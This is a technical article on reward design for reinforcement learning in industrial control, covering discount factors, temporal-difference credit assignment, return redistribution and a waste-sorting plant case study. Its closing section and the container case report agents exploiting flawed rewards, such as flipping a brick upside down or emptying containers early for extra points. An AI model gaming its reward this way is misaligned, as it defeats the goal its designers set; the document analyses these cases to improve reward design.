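Even an agent that knows about the larger reward may open the oven early. At the start of the cure, the finished part is worth

- $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ points with a discount factor of 0.99, and
- $0.999^{300} \approx 0.741$ points with a discount factor of 0.999.

With a discount factor of 0.99, taking 0.1 points now gives the higher return, and more training only makes the agent more likely to take them. The reward formula correctly ranks a finished part above a spoiled one, but discounting reverses the ranking. The two options have equal returns at $\gamma \approx 0.9924$.

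A common rule of thumb is the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its value. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in minutes depends on how often the agent acts. If engineers shorten the oven controller's steps from a minute to ten seconds and leave $\gamma$ at 0.99, the finished part is 1,800 steps away and its reward is discounted to almost nothing. Keeping the same discount per minute requires $\gamma = 0.99^{1/6} \approx 0.9983$. A controller can also ignore all rewards beyond a fixed time, as in the cooling trials, where the limit was 15 minutes.

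Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ can make an agent's choices worse before it makes them better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which one path earns 10 points immediately and the other earns 0, then 50, then −50. The second path is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, so the agent prefers it only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Running a machine too hard could follow the same pattern, with extra output first and a repair bill later. An agent with a moderate discount factor would then give the output too much weight relative to the repair, and do worse than one that considers only the next reward.

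### The price of a higher factor

Setting $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the return harder to estimate, because it includes more random events. If the reward at each step has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the return over a long run has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}},$$

which is about 7σ at 0.99 and 22σ at 0.999. Averaging out the extra noise takes about ten times as many runs. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly describes discounting as a compromise that reduces the variance of the estimates but biases the objective.

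Learning also slows down. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains this by treating discounting as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that a run stops at each step. Run length then has a mean of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and a variance of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the mean and standard deviation are both about 1,000 steps.

Experiments show the same trade-off. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 items on a grid and judged them by the undiscounted total collected. They tried discount factors up to 1, but the best was 0.938 when the items were close together and 0.969 when they were more scattered. A task with a large, distant reward that disappeared after a time limit needed about 0.992. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a search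 algorithm, higher discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

Engineers can therefore first calculate the lowest discount factor at which the behaviour they want clearly scores best, and raise it only if the trained agent is still too short-sighted. For the oven, a factor of 0.995 would make the finished part worth 0.22 points at the start, about twice the reward for opening early.

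### Delays in the Siemens benchmark

The industrial benchmark of Hein and colleagues contains several kinds of delayed effect. The agent adjusts three settings (velocity, gain and shift), while an outside load may also vary. Lowering velocity or gain reduces the operating cost but increases fatigue. The operating cost enters the reward five to nine steps late, while fatigue responds to new settings immediately.

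Discounting changes the balance of this trade-off because only one side is delayed. The delayed operating cost keeps 93% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 48% at $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting at 0.9 therefore has roughly the same effect as raising the weight on fatigue from 3 to 6.2.

Fatigue also has a slow component. Two hidden variables build up under some settings, partly at random. Once either passes 1.2, it grows by 10% a step until the agent moves to settings that reset it, and fatigue can almost triple. In one run with random actions, this runaway growth began after 80 to 90 steps. The reward could therefore fall long after the actions that started the growth.

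An agent is penalised if it keeps the shift setting at the value with the best immediate reward, because the low-penalty region moves away and the penalty grows with each step. The best policy moves the setting slowly back and forth. The best fixed value is in a neutral zone where the reward is lower at first.

The agent observes six readings, but the benchmark's full state has 20 values, nine of which are past operating costs. The agent can work out those nine from past readings of load, velocity and gain, so it needs a memory of at least nine steps. Without that memory, it can't tell whether a high cost comes from its present settings or from earlier ones. The hidden fatigue variables are harder to recover because they depend on chance.

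Newer benchmarks also include delays. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) tests its method on NeoRL2, a 2025 collection that includes tasks modelled on industrial control with pronounced time lags. The method came first on four of the seven data sets.

### How a late reward travels backwards

Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. One-step *temporal-difference learning* adjusts this estimate after every step, using the estimate for the next step:

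$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a batch has four steps, and the only reward is a yield of 80 points after the last one. With $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and all estimates starting at zero, repeating the same actions gives:

| After batch | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
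|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 75 |

In the first batch, only step 4 leads directly to a reward. In the second, the update for step 3 uses the 40 points already recorded for step 4, and so on. The estimate for step 1 doesn't change until the fourth batch. With 300 steps and a more typical $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate for step 1 would take about 3,000 batches to reach half its correct value. An algorithm can reuse stored batches, but it still has to make the updates.

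On this fixed sequence, the number of batches grows roughly in proportion to the delay. But Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

Errors in value estimates also pass backwards from later states to earlier ones. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without discounting, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the episode. If the one-step errors are random and only weakly related, their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. A typical one-step error of 0.1 then produces an error of about 2 at the start of a 400-step episode. If all the errors had the same sign, the total would be 40.

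A low training error therefore does not prove that the agent values its early actions correctly. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all, which suggests that the length of the chain is the problem.

### Learning from whole episodes

*Monte Carlo* learning avoids the chain by waiting until the episode ends and using the actual return as the target for every step. In the four-step example, all four estimates would move to 40 after the first batch.

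Learning from a delayed reward is difficult because the target for an early action includes noise from everything that happened afterwards. Suppose a better heating rate raises the yield by 1 point, while differences in raw material and later decisions make yields vary with a standard deviation of 10. Detecting that improvement at two standard errors takes about 800 batches at each heating rate. Most plants cannot run that many, though it may be feasible in a simulator.

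Stöckermann and colleagues found that, in their five-machine factory, PPO trained much more steadily on complete episodes than on fragments of them. In the larger factories, complete episodes produced too much data to process.

Tassel and colleagues, like Stöckermann and colleagues, used an evolution strategy. They scored each policy on six simulated months of a public chip-factory benchmark, which requires about 7.25 million scheduling steps a year. The score also included unfinished orders, using a forecast of when each would be complete, because an agent could otherwise do well on finished orders but leave the factory in a bad state at the end of the six months.

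In the version of the factory with few products and high volumes, the agent delivered 45% of regular orders on time, compared with none under two standard dispatching rules. The average time in the factory was 52.2 days, against at least 70.8 under the rules, and the overall cost score was 12.7% lower than under the better rule. Although the score covered the whole episode, it contained a questionable trade-off, because its fixed penalty of 10 for each late order favoured a few very late orders over many slightly late ones. With a penalty of 5, fewer orders were on time but the average time in the factory was shorter.

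*Multi-step* targets are a compromise between the two methods. They add the recorded rewards from several steps to an estimate of the rest. Delayed rewards influence the estimates for earlier actions sooner, but the target also includes the effects of any poor decisions in the record. If an old controller wasted energy at step 5, a ten-step target makes the action at step 1 look worse, even if the new agent would have acted differently at step 5.

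Xu and colleagues' algorithm decides at each step whether to keep following the recorded actions. It generates several alternatives to the next recorded action and continues only if the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best alternative. The method did better than fixed-length targets on long simulated tasks. Most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps, so choosing which actions to follow mattered more than following them for many steps.

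### Deciding only at events

The oven controller could make a decision only when something relevant happens, such as the part reaching its curing temperature, instead of every minute. If the 300 minutes contain six such events, a late reward has to pass through six updates instead of 300. An agent that chooses at random between opening and waiting would also choose to wait all six times in one of every 64 episodes, on average.

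Engineers then have to choose whether to discount per decision or by elapsed time. If $\gamma = 0.99$ applies once per decision, the finished part is worth $0.99^6 \approx 0.94$ at the start, and the agent waits. But the discount no longer favours a fast process over a slow one with the same number of decisions. If discounting follows elapsed time, the part is still worth 0.049 and the agent still opens the door early. Fewer decisions make credit assignment easier in both cases. The list of events also has to include alarms, or the agent can't react to a fault between decisions.

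In a large factory, one machine may take three hours to process a lot (a group of wafers), while the agent makes hundreds of decisions about other machines. Standard learning links each decision to the next one, which probably concerns an unrelated machine. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) instead link the state when a machine starts a job to the state when it finishes that job.

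They also group the events that start within a stretch of time. For each event $e$, they calculate

$$\delta_e = Q(s,a) - r^e - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r^e$ is the event's own reward and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state when it finishes. The remainder $\delta_e$ is the part of the estimate that these two terms don't account for. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the average of $\delta_e$ over the group matches the factory-wide reward for that period. No single decision has to account for the whole factory's result.

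The study used a detailed simulator with 31 scenarios from a real chip factory, 21 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers ran each test three times, over 90 shifts. They first trained agents on about 7 million recorded decisions by a random policy. At this stage the reward covered only processing time, idle time and violations of a corrosion limit. They compared four ways of using these records with two algorithms, double Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. The table gives throughput relative to a first-in-first-out rule.

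| Learning target | Double Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discounted sequence of decisions | −3.4% | −5.1% |
| Average reward, with values from one main event | +5.6% | +13.2% |
| Each event separately | +16.2% | +10.1% |
| Events as a group | +18.0% | +14.7% |

Most of double Q-learning's improvement came from no longer treating the decisions as one discounted sequence. Grouping the events improved on learning from each event separately by only 1.8 points, well within the margins of error of about 5 points. A simple rule that always picks the shortest job improved on first-in-first-out by 13.9%, so double Q-learning's gain over that rule was much smaller than its gain over first-in-first-out.

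The researchers then trained the agents in the simulator, giving one factory-wide reward for each 360-minute segment, which typically contained thousands of decisions. The best agent, trained with SAC, reached +20.7%. In a separate test, PPO agents trained from scratch reached +15.9% with the segment reward alone and +14.0% with the dense event rewards added. The margins overlap, so this is weak evidence against the dense rewards, but the agents could clearly learn without them.

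The segment reward measures the *change* in output and machine use, so steady high output receives no reward. Higher output still raises an ordinary discounted return over an endless run, because the changes add up to a constant plus a weighted sum of the output levels. Yeganeh and colleagues caution that their grouped objective lacks a full theoretical basis and that they don't know when it preserves the best policy. The data covered only about a month of production, and the reward left out due dates.

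### Redistributing the return

*Return redistribution* moves a late reward to the steps that seem to have caused it. In RUDDER, the method that introduced the idea, a neural network with memory (an LSTM) predicts the final return at every step from the batch so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction from the previous step.

Suppose the predicted final yield of a chemical batch develops as follows:

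| Stage | Predicted yield | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | – |
| After heating | 50 | 0 |
| After adding the catalyst | 80 | +30 |
| After a brief overshoot in temperature | 78 | −2 |
| After correcting the temperature | 80 | +2 |

The step rewards add up to 30, and the starting prediction of 50 brings the total to 80. The agent can learn immediately that adding the catalyst in this way was a good decision. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward after each step is zero, so the agent can estimate an action's value just by averaging the rewards that directly follow it.

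The numbers are the same as in potential-based shaping with the predicted yield as the potential, apart from the constant 50. But the predictor can use the batch's whole history, and it learns from finished batches instead of using an engineer's formula.

### When the predictor is wrong

If the final prediction is 80 but the laboratory measures 60, RUDDER adds a correction of −20 at the end. The total reward then always matches the real yield, and the best policy stays the same. Without the correction, the agent would maximise the *predicted* yield and could learn to produce whatever readings the predictor associates with a good batch.

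The correction makes the rewards add up to the right total but can still assign them to the wrong steps. Suppose the heating rate determines the yield, but the predictor's estimate rises only when the catalyst reacts well. The 30 points then go to the catalyst step, and the agent still has to learn that the heating led to the result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a related problem "explaining away", in which later states already contain enough information to predict the return, so the earlier actions that caused it get no credit. They address this by giving the predictor the differences between consecutive states and actions instead of the full states. Random fluctuations in the prediction also create false rewards, which cancel out over the episode but make learning noisier.

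The guarantee assumes that $\gamma = 1$. Suppose an action at step 100 of a 300-step batch raises the predicted yield by 30 points, and the correction at the end subtracts all 30. Without discounting, the agent gains nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the early reward is worth 11.0 points when discounted to the start of the batch and the correction subtracts only 1.5, so the agent gains 9.5 points from a wrong prediction. Engineers who redistribute a return should therefore avoid discounting, or discount the predictions in the same way as the shaping terms in the previous section.

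In small test problems, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, by a margin that grew with the delay. But across 52 Atari video games, adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 and slowed it in 20, and final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. The researchers note that RUDDER's predictor takes extra time to train and performs poorly on very long sequences, and that the method may not help when rewards aren't delayed.

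Later methods differ mainly in how they divide the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, and the simplest gives every step an equal share. In the four-step batch, each step would get 20 points, and useful differences would appear only after averaging over many batches. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) divides the return using a Gaussian process, a statistical model.

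Work from 2026 focuses on what caused the outcome. A rise in predicted yield may be due to luck, such as an unusually pure catalyst. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an action credit only if changing it would have altered the expected result, so the agent gets no credit for lucky events. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward along a chain of explanations for the outcome, again without changing the total. However, *RREDCoT* (2026), which applies redistribution to language-model reasoning, notes that estimating the value of every segment by extra sampling can be too slow for training, while using fewer segments gives coarser credit.

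None of these methods can redistribute the reward from a success that has never happened. The version of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training its predictor only after more than 256 episodes and at least two different returns. If every batch so far has yielded 50, the predictor has no differences to learn from. Recorded batches from skilled operators could provide those differences, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest using human demonstrations in this way.

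## A worked case: emptying containers in a waste-sorting plant

Researchers at Ruhr-University Bochum have studied one scheduling problem from a plastic-sorting plant in a series of papers. They revised the reward more than once, largely because their agents kept emptying containers at the wrong times. The papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025 show how a rare reward, a hard limit and a shared machine interact.

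### The task

The plant sorts plastic into containers, each for one material. Once a container holds enough, the controller empties it onto a conveyor belt, which takes the material to a processing unit that presses it into bales. At each step the agent can either empty one container completely or do nothing. If no processing unit is free, the request fails and the container keeps filling.

The 2023 paper introduced the simulator, *ContainerGym*, which the researchers fitted to data from the plant. The volume $v$ in a container changes at each step by

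$$v_{t+1} = \max(0,\; v_t + \alpha + \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average inflow and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Pressing a volume $v$ takes

$$g(v) = \beta + \lambda \lfloor v/b \rfloor$$

seconds. Here $b$ is the size of a bale, $\lambda$ is the time per bale, $\beta$ is the start-up time, and the brackets round down to whole bales. Every emptying costs the full start-up time, so many small emptyings occupy the unit for longer than a few large ones.

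Each container has one or more ideal volumes, which are multiples of its bale size. Material left over after the last whole bale has to return to the container, which uses a lot of energy. A container holds at most 40 units of volume, and an overflow stops the plant until staff restart it.

The slowest containers take up to five hours, or 300 one-minute steps, to reach their ideal volume. With 11 containers, an untrained agent that chooses at random among its 12 actions has about a one in 200 billion chance of leaving a given container alone for that long, assuming no requests fail. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting would also shrink the reward as much as in the 300-minute oven example.

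### The first reward

The 2023 reward for emptying a container follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve around each ideal volume. With a single ideal volume $v^*$, it is

$$r(v) = -0.1 + 1.1\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-v^*)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where $w$ is the width of the bell. A perfectly timed emptying earns 1 point and a badly timed one earns close to −0.1. Doing nothing earns 0, a request that fails earns −0.1, and an overflow earns −1 and ends the episode. Where a container has several ideal volumes, each has its own bell, and the best one has the highest peak.

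The researchers trained agents with PPO and two other standard algorithms. With five containers, two processing units and one-minute steps, PPO emptied the two slowest containers too early. More than 90% of one container's emptyings were within about 3 units of its third-best volume. Two-minute steps halve the number of decisions before the reward, and agents trained with them emptied these containers closer to the best volume. The median PPO agent's total reward rose from 29.9 to 49.8. However, every test used two-minute steps, which may have favoured the agents trained with them.

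In a control experiment, the researchers gave 11 containers 11 processing units, so that one was always free when needed. No algorithm learned to empty each container at its ideal volume. A simple rule that empties the first container within 1 unit of its ideal volume came much closer. The rule emptied a container in 17.4% of steps, compared with more than 30% for PPO, and about 90% of the rule's positive rewards were between 0.75 and 1.

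These figures are enough for the rough check described in the background section, which scores an existing controller with the agent's own reward formula. Over a full 600-step test, the rule would empty containers about 104 times and earn roughly 70 points or more, while the best PPO agent averaged 47.8. The agents had therefore failed to learn behaviour that the reward already favoured, so rewriting the goal would not have been the obvious fix.

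The overflow penalty was a weaker part of the design. It was the same size as the reward for one perfect emptying. An overflow also ended the episode, so the agent lost any future rewards, but late in an episode few of these remained.

### How early emptying can earn more

The width of the bell can also make the reward wrong. Suppose a container has an ideal volume of 25 and the bell has a width of 10 (a deliberately wide example). Emptying it at 20 then earns 0.87 points. Five emptyings at 20 use the same 100 units of material as four at 25, but they earn 4.35 points instead of 4. An agent that maximises this reward empties the container too early and too often.

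With a bell width of 5, emptying at a volume of 20 earns only 0.57 points, so five emptyings earn 2.8 and waiting is better. But a narrow bell gives an untrained agent less guidance, because the agent receives about the same small penalty at nearly every volume it tries.

Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers (2024), in *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning*, describe this unwanted behaviour as greedy. An agent can collect more reward in an episode by emptying a container too early many times than by emptying it less often at the right time. Each extra emptying needs another start-up, which wastes energy and blocks the processing units. Meanwhile, other containers fill past their ideal volumes, and some may overflow.

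### A reward for waiting

The 2024 paper kept the bell-shaped reward and added several others. The *positional reward* gives the agent feedback at every step while the containers fill. For a container with ideal volume $v^*$ and current volume $v$, it is

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sqrt{\dfrac{v^*-v}{v^*}} & \text{if } v \le v^* \\[2mm] -0.1 & \text{if } v > v^* \end{cases}$$

and the agent receives the sum over all containers.

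The following figures are calculated from this formula, not taken from the paper. They assume an ideal volume of 25 and steady filling. The last column gives the container's average positional reward per step if the agent always empties it at that volume.

| Volume | Positional reward at that step | Average per step if always emptied there |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
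| 24 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 26 | −0.10 | 0.32 |

If the agent empties the container at a volume of 24, it gives up a reward of 0.80 per step that is still rising for one that starts again near zero, so it does better by waiting. Once the volume passes 25, the reward drops to −0.1 per step and emptying becomes worthwhile. The agent can learn this from a few steps near the ideal volume, without first having to wait 300 steps by chance.

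The positional reward is much larger than the reward it supports. The agent earns about 100 points while a container fills over 300 steps, but at most 1 point for emptying it. The positional reward also lacks the potential-based form that would guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the agent could hold a container at 24, it would earn 0.80 per step forever and never produce a bale. Only the continued inflow of material prevents this.

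When two containers are about to need the same processing unit, a good controller empties one of them early. The positional reward discourages this, so it suits a stage of training in which containers don't need the same unit at the same time.

The researchers also raised the overflow penalty from 1 point to 30, so that one overflow cancelled out the points from 30 perfect emptyings, and added 0.2 points for every step without an overflow. Finally, a *precision reward* gives 1 point for emptying within 0.5 units of the ideal volume and −0.1 otherwise. It removes the advantage of emptying at 20, but an agent that has not yet learned roughly when to empty a container will rarely hit such a narrow range.

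### Training in five phases

Pendyala and colleagues addressed this with a curriculum that starts with an easy version of the plant and an informative reward, then moves to the real conditions and a stricter reward.

| Phase | Training steps | Episode length | Plant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 25 steps of 30 seconds | Steady filling, one unit per container | Bell-shaped, positional and overflow rewards |
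| 2 | 1 million | As in phase 1 | As in phase 1 | Precision reward |
| 3 | 1 million | As in phase 1 | As in phase 1 | Precision reward with a small penalty for every emptying |
| 4 | 0.5 million | Up to 600 steps of 60 seconds | Random filling, shared units | Precision reward, with the policy frozen |
| 5 | 0.5 million | As in phase 4 | As in phase 4 | Precision reward |

Useful actions are common in the first phase because the researchers chose starting volumes that allowed at least 8 to 11 rewarding emptyings in each 25-step episode. In the full task, the finished agent made only 56 emptyings in 600 steps.

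The penalty in phase 3 targets the greedy behaviour directly. Under the precision reward alone, a hit earns 1 point and a miss loses 0.1, so emptying a container has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 1 in 11. The short episodes further encourage such guesses, because most end before the wait for a slow container to refill reduces the agent's reward. The paper does not give the size of the penalty, but an extra 0.2 points per emptying, for example, would raise the required chance of a hit to 27%. A penalty above 1 point would give even a perfect emptying a negative reward.

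Phase 4 introduces the random filling and the shared units all at once. PPO trains two neural networks, a policy that chooses actions and a second network that predicts the return. After this change the predictions are wrong, and an agent that used them to update its policy could lose what it had learned. The researchers therefore froze the policy and trained only the prediction network. In phase 5 they let the policy change again, with a tight limit on how far its action probabilities could move.

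This preserves what the agent learned early but limits how much it can learn later. The agent spent 3.5 million of its 4.5 million training steps in a plant where containers never competed for a unit. Its policy could adapt to competition only during the last 0.5 million steps, and only slowly. That may be one reason the agent never learned to plan for busy units.

### Results from 2024

The researchers simulated a plant with 11 containers and two processing units. They compared the curriculum agent with a PPO agent trained only on the bell-shaped reward and with a hand-written rule close to the plant's current semi-automated policy. The rule empties containers at their ideal volumes when it can, and makes an emergency emptying when a container reaches 37 units.

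| Controller | Average deviation from ideal volume | Emptyings | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PPO agent | 15.16 | 62 | 27.11% |
| Hand-written rule | 4.47 | 62 | 0% |
| Curriculum agent | 3.55 | 56 | 1.7% |

The curriculum agent also kept the processing units busy for 12% less time than the rule and 24% less than the simple agent, so it seems to have stopped emptying containers too often.

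Its 1.7% violation rate is less impressive than it looks. A violation means a container's volume exceeded 40 units, the point at which the real plant would have to stop. The table appears to count emptyings per ten-hour episode. If so, 1.7% of 56 emptyings is about one violation every ten hours. Pendyala and colleagues call this near zero, but they also say an overflow must be avoided whatever the trade-off. An operator who took that seriously would choose the rule and accept six more emptyings and slightly less accurate timing.

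Adding the rule's emergency limit to the curriculum agent might combine the advantages of both, but the paper reports no such test. The limit would also fail whenever both units were busy.

The comparison with the simple agent is weak evidence that the curriculum itself helped. That agent trained for only one of the three goals, accurate volumes, so its poor safety is partly due to a goal missing from its reward. The researchers report that an agent trained from scratch on all three goals also failed, because most of its training episodes ended early in an overflow, but they left that agent out of the published comparison. They also didn't remove the phases one at a time, so it is unclear whether the positional reward, the short episodes or the penalty on emptying made the most difference.

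The figures for both PPO agents come from the best of 15 training runs, so they don't show how often the method fails. An engineer can still reasonably train 15 agents and install the best one. The researchers also added action masking after training to block emptyings that the layout or busy units made impossible, so the good results come from the agent and the mask together.

### Two target volumes and one shared unit

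*Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (Pendyala and Glasmachers, 2025) studies a setting with more competition for processing, in which 7 to 12 containers share a single unit. Each container has two target volumes for emptying. The higher, at around 60–75% of capacity, makes better use of the unit. The lower, at around 30–40%, is a fallback for when waiting is risky.

The curriculum used three reward functions in sequence. The first had a bell-shaped peak only at the higher target volume, so that the agent learned to wait. The second added a peak at the lower target. The third gave 1 point for emptying a container within 1 unit of either target and nothing at other volumes.

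PPO agents trained without the curriculum never used the higher target in the plants with 7 to 11 containers. Pendyala and Glasmachers attribute this to short-sightedness when rewards are rare. The reward may also have contributed. If the targets are 14 and 28 units, the third reward gives 2 points for emptying twice at 14 and 1 point for emptying once at 28, although the amount of material is the same. The lower target therefore earns more reward, unless the extra use of the processing unit causes enough trouble elsewhere to offset the gain.

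The paper describes the untrained agents' reward only as the final one with several peaks, so it could also be the second reward, with a smaller peak at the lower target. In this example, the lower target would still be the better choice if its peak were worth more than half a point. Either way, an agent that always chose the lower target might have been maximising its reward. The curriculum agents mostly used the higher target, perhaps because they learned it first and the tight limit on later changes kept them from abandoning it.

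The curriculum agents still failed to anticipate *collisions*, in which several containers approach or pass their targets while the unit is busy. The researchers didn't try to fix this with another reward term. They trained a separate model to predict collisions and used it to override the agent:

1. They simulated pairs of containers filling at random rates, with two million repetitions, and recorded which situations led to a collision.
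2. From these records they trained a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to estimate the chance of a collision from the two containers' volumes, fill rates and distances from their targets.
3. During operation, if the agent chooses to empty a container, the system carries out that choice.
4. If the agent chooses to wait, the classifier checks every pair of containers. When a container near its target has a collision risk above a set threshold, the system empties the one most at risk.

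Most of the computing happens in advance, so the check is fast enough to run at every step. Unlike an action mask, the override forces the agent to act when waiting is dangerous.

| Containers per unit | Collision steps, best run: before → after | Collision steps, median run: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72.4 → 22.0 | 81.6 → 34.4 |
| 8 | 77.2 → 66.2 | 98.6 → 80.6 |
| 9 | 117.0 → 89.8 | 153.4 → 117.0 |
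| 10 | 154.6 → 138.2 | 189.8 → 145.4 |
| 11 | 130.8 → 83.2 | 156.4 → 148.4 |
| 12 | 126.4 → 117.4 | 195.8 → 175.6 |

Each figure is the number of steps with a collision in a 600-step episode, without and with the override. With seven containers, the reduction is large in both the best and the median run. With other numbers of containers it is smaller, and in the median run with 11 only 5%, well within the variation between tests. The paper recommends the method for up to about 11 containers per unit, but these results strongly support using it only for seven.

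The "best" run for each method is the one with the fewest collision steps, so those figures overstate how well both methods usually perform. The median column is a better guide to what an engineer should expect from a single training run.

### The price of fewer collisions

With seven containers, the best curriculum agent used the higher target about 46 times as often as the lower one, but it used the two equally with the override. The average number of emptyings per container rose from 20.0 to 25.6. The system thus avoided collisions partly by returning to smaller, more frequent emptyings, the behaviour that the 2024 penalty was meant to discourage.

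That may be a sensible trade, since an overflow costs far more than an extra start-up. The share of emptyings more than 5 units above the higher target also fell at every ratio of containers to units. But we can't judge whether the trade was worthwhile from the collision count alone, because a controller that emptied every container well before either target would have almost no collisions and still run the plant badly.

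The other measures don't settle the question either. Pendyala and Glasmachers report that the system processed at least as much material with the override. But over a long run, any controller that avoids overflows processes nearly everything that flows in, so this measure hardly distinguishes a good controller from a mediocre one. They also count less idle time at the processing unit as an improvement, whereas the 2024 paper counted *less use* of the units as an energy saving. Extra start-ups reduce idle time without producing more bales. With seven containers, the average reward per emptying rose from 0.4 to 0.7, but if this score used the third reward, hitting either target earned the maximum score.

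A more useful comparison would price each start-up, bale and stoppage, then add up the cost of a day's operation. The plant's operators could probably estimate all three prices.

### Learned agents and the simple rule

The 2025 experiments compared only learned agents and left out the hand-written rule. That rule had no violations in the 2024 tests, but each unit served fewer containers in those tests. It is therefore unclear whether the collision predictor does better than a rule with an emergency limit when one unit serves seven or more containers.

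All the reported results come from simulation. *Optimizing Industrial Processes through Reinforcement Learning* (Pendyala, 2026) summarises the whole project as a benchmark, a curriculum and a collision model, and mentions no trial in the plant. The simulators also simplify the plant, for example by leaving out shutdown periods.

A related study, *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025), did compare its agents with a simple rule, which emptied the fullest container as soon as a press was free. The study combined the container task with an earlier sorting stage, using five containers and two presses. Without action masking, every PPO agent finished with a negative total reward, far below the rule's. Masking raised all the agents' scores above zero, but the rule still scored highest.

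The pressing reward in that study gave points for producing whole bales and, at every step, for keeping the containers full. The second part was supposed to encourage throughput, but it rewarded stored material rather than output. Like the positional reward, it relies on the inflow to stop the agent from holding on to material.

The evidence that the rule outperforms the agents is not conclusive. The agents trained for only 100,000 steps with a single random seed, compared with 4.5 million steps for the 2024 curriculum agent. Maus and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule may suit their simulator particularly well. The simulator left out sensor noise, which might affect the rule and the agents differently.

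## Documented cases of agents doing what the reward paid for

The waste-sorting agents emptied containers too early because many poorly timed emptyings could earn more reward than a few well-timed ones. Researchers have documented similar behaviour in robotics, safety testing and hardware design. Most of them found the fault by watching the agent, in some cases while its score was still rising, and rarely by reading the reward formula.

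### Paying for a partial result

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An untrained agent almost never stacks the bricks by chance, so the researchers also rewarded earlier stages, such as reaching the first brick and lifting it.

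Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for lifting a brick, one version of which depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The agent turned the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick off the table.

Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller description of success would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues' published reward counts a brick as lifted once it is at least 3 cm above the table, a height they thought it could reach only if the arm was holding it. They do not report a separate result for this change.

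Another of their agents lifted the brick but never stacked it. The reward for holding the brick stopped when the agent let go, before the reward for stacking began. The published values are 0.25 points per step for a lifted brick and 1 point per step for a finished stack. Suppose 100 steps remain and the agent goes five steps without reward after letting go. Holding the brick earns 25 points, a successful stack earns 95 and a failed attempt earns nothing (ignoring discounting and second attempts). Stacking is then worth trying only if it succeeds more than 26% of the time, and an agent that is still learning to stack will succeed less often than that.

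The most detailed version of the reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5 points per step as the held brick approaches the stacking position. Agents therefore earn more for holding the brick, but they also move it to where letting go is likely to succeed. Of the four rewards compared, only this one led agents to learn the whole task from the normal starting position.

The researchers also started attempts partway through successful runs by a trained controller. Every agent then learned the task from the stacking reward alone, so the intermediate rewards, which had loopholes, were no longer needed. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

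### Paying at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used an agent to look for faults in a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The tests ran in a simulator but used a real controller's control code. The agent steered a simulated worker and had to cause collisions that exposed a flaw in the robot's safety system. Collisions did not count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

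At each step, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 100 \text{ to } 200 & \text{for a collision, depending on both speeds} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if the robot is moving at distance } d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

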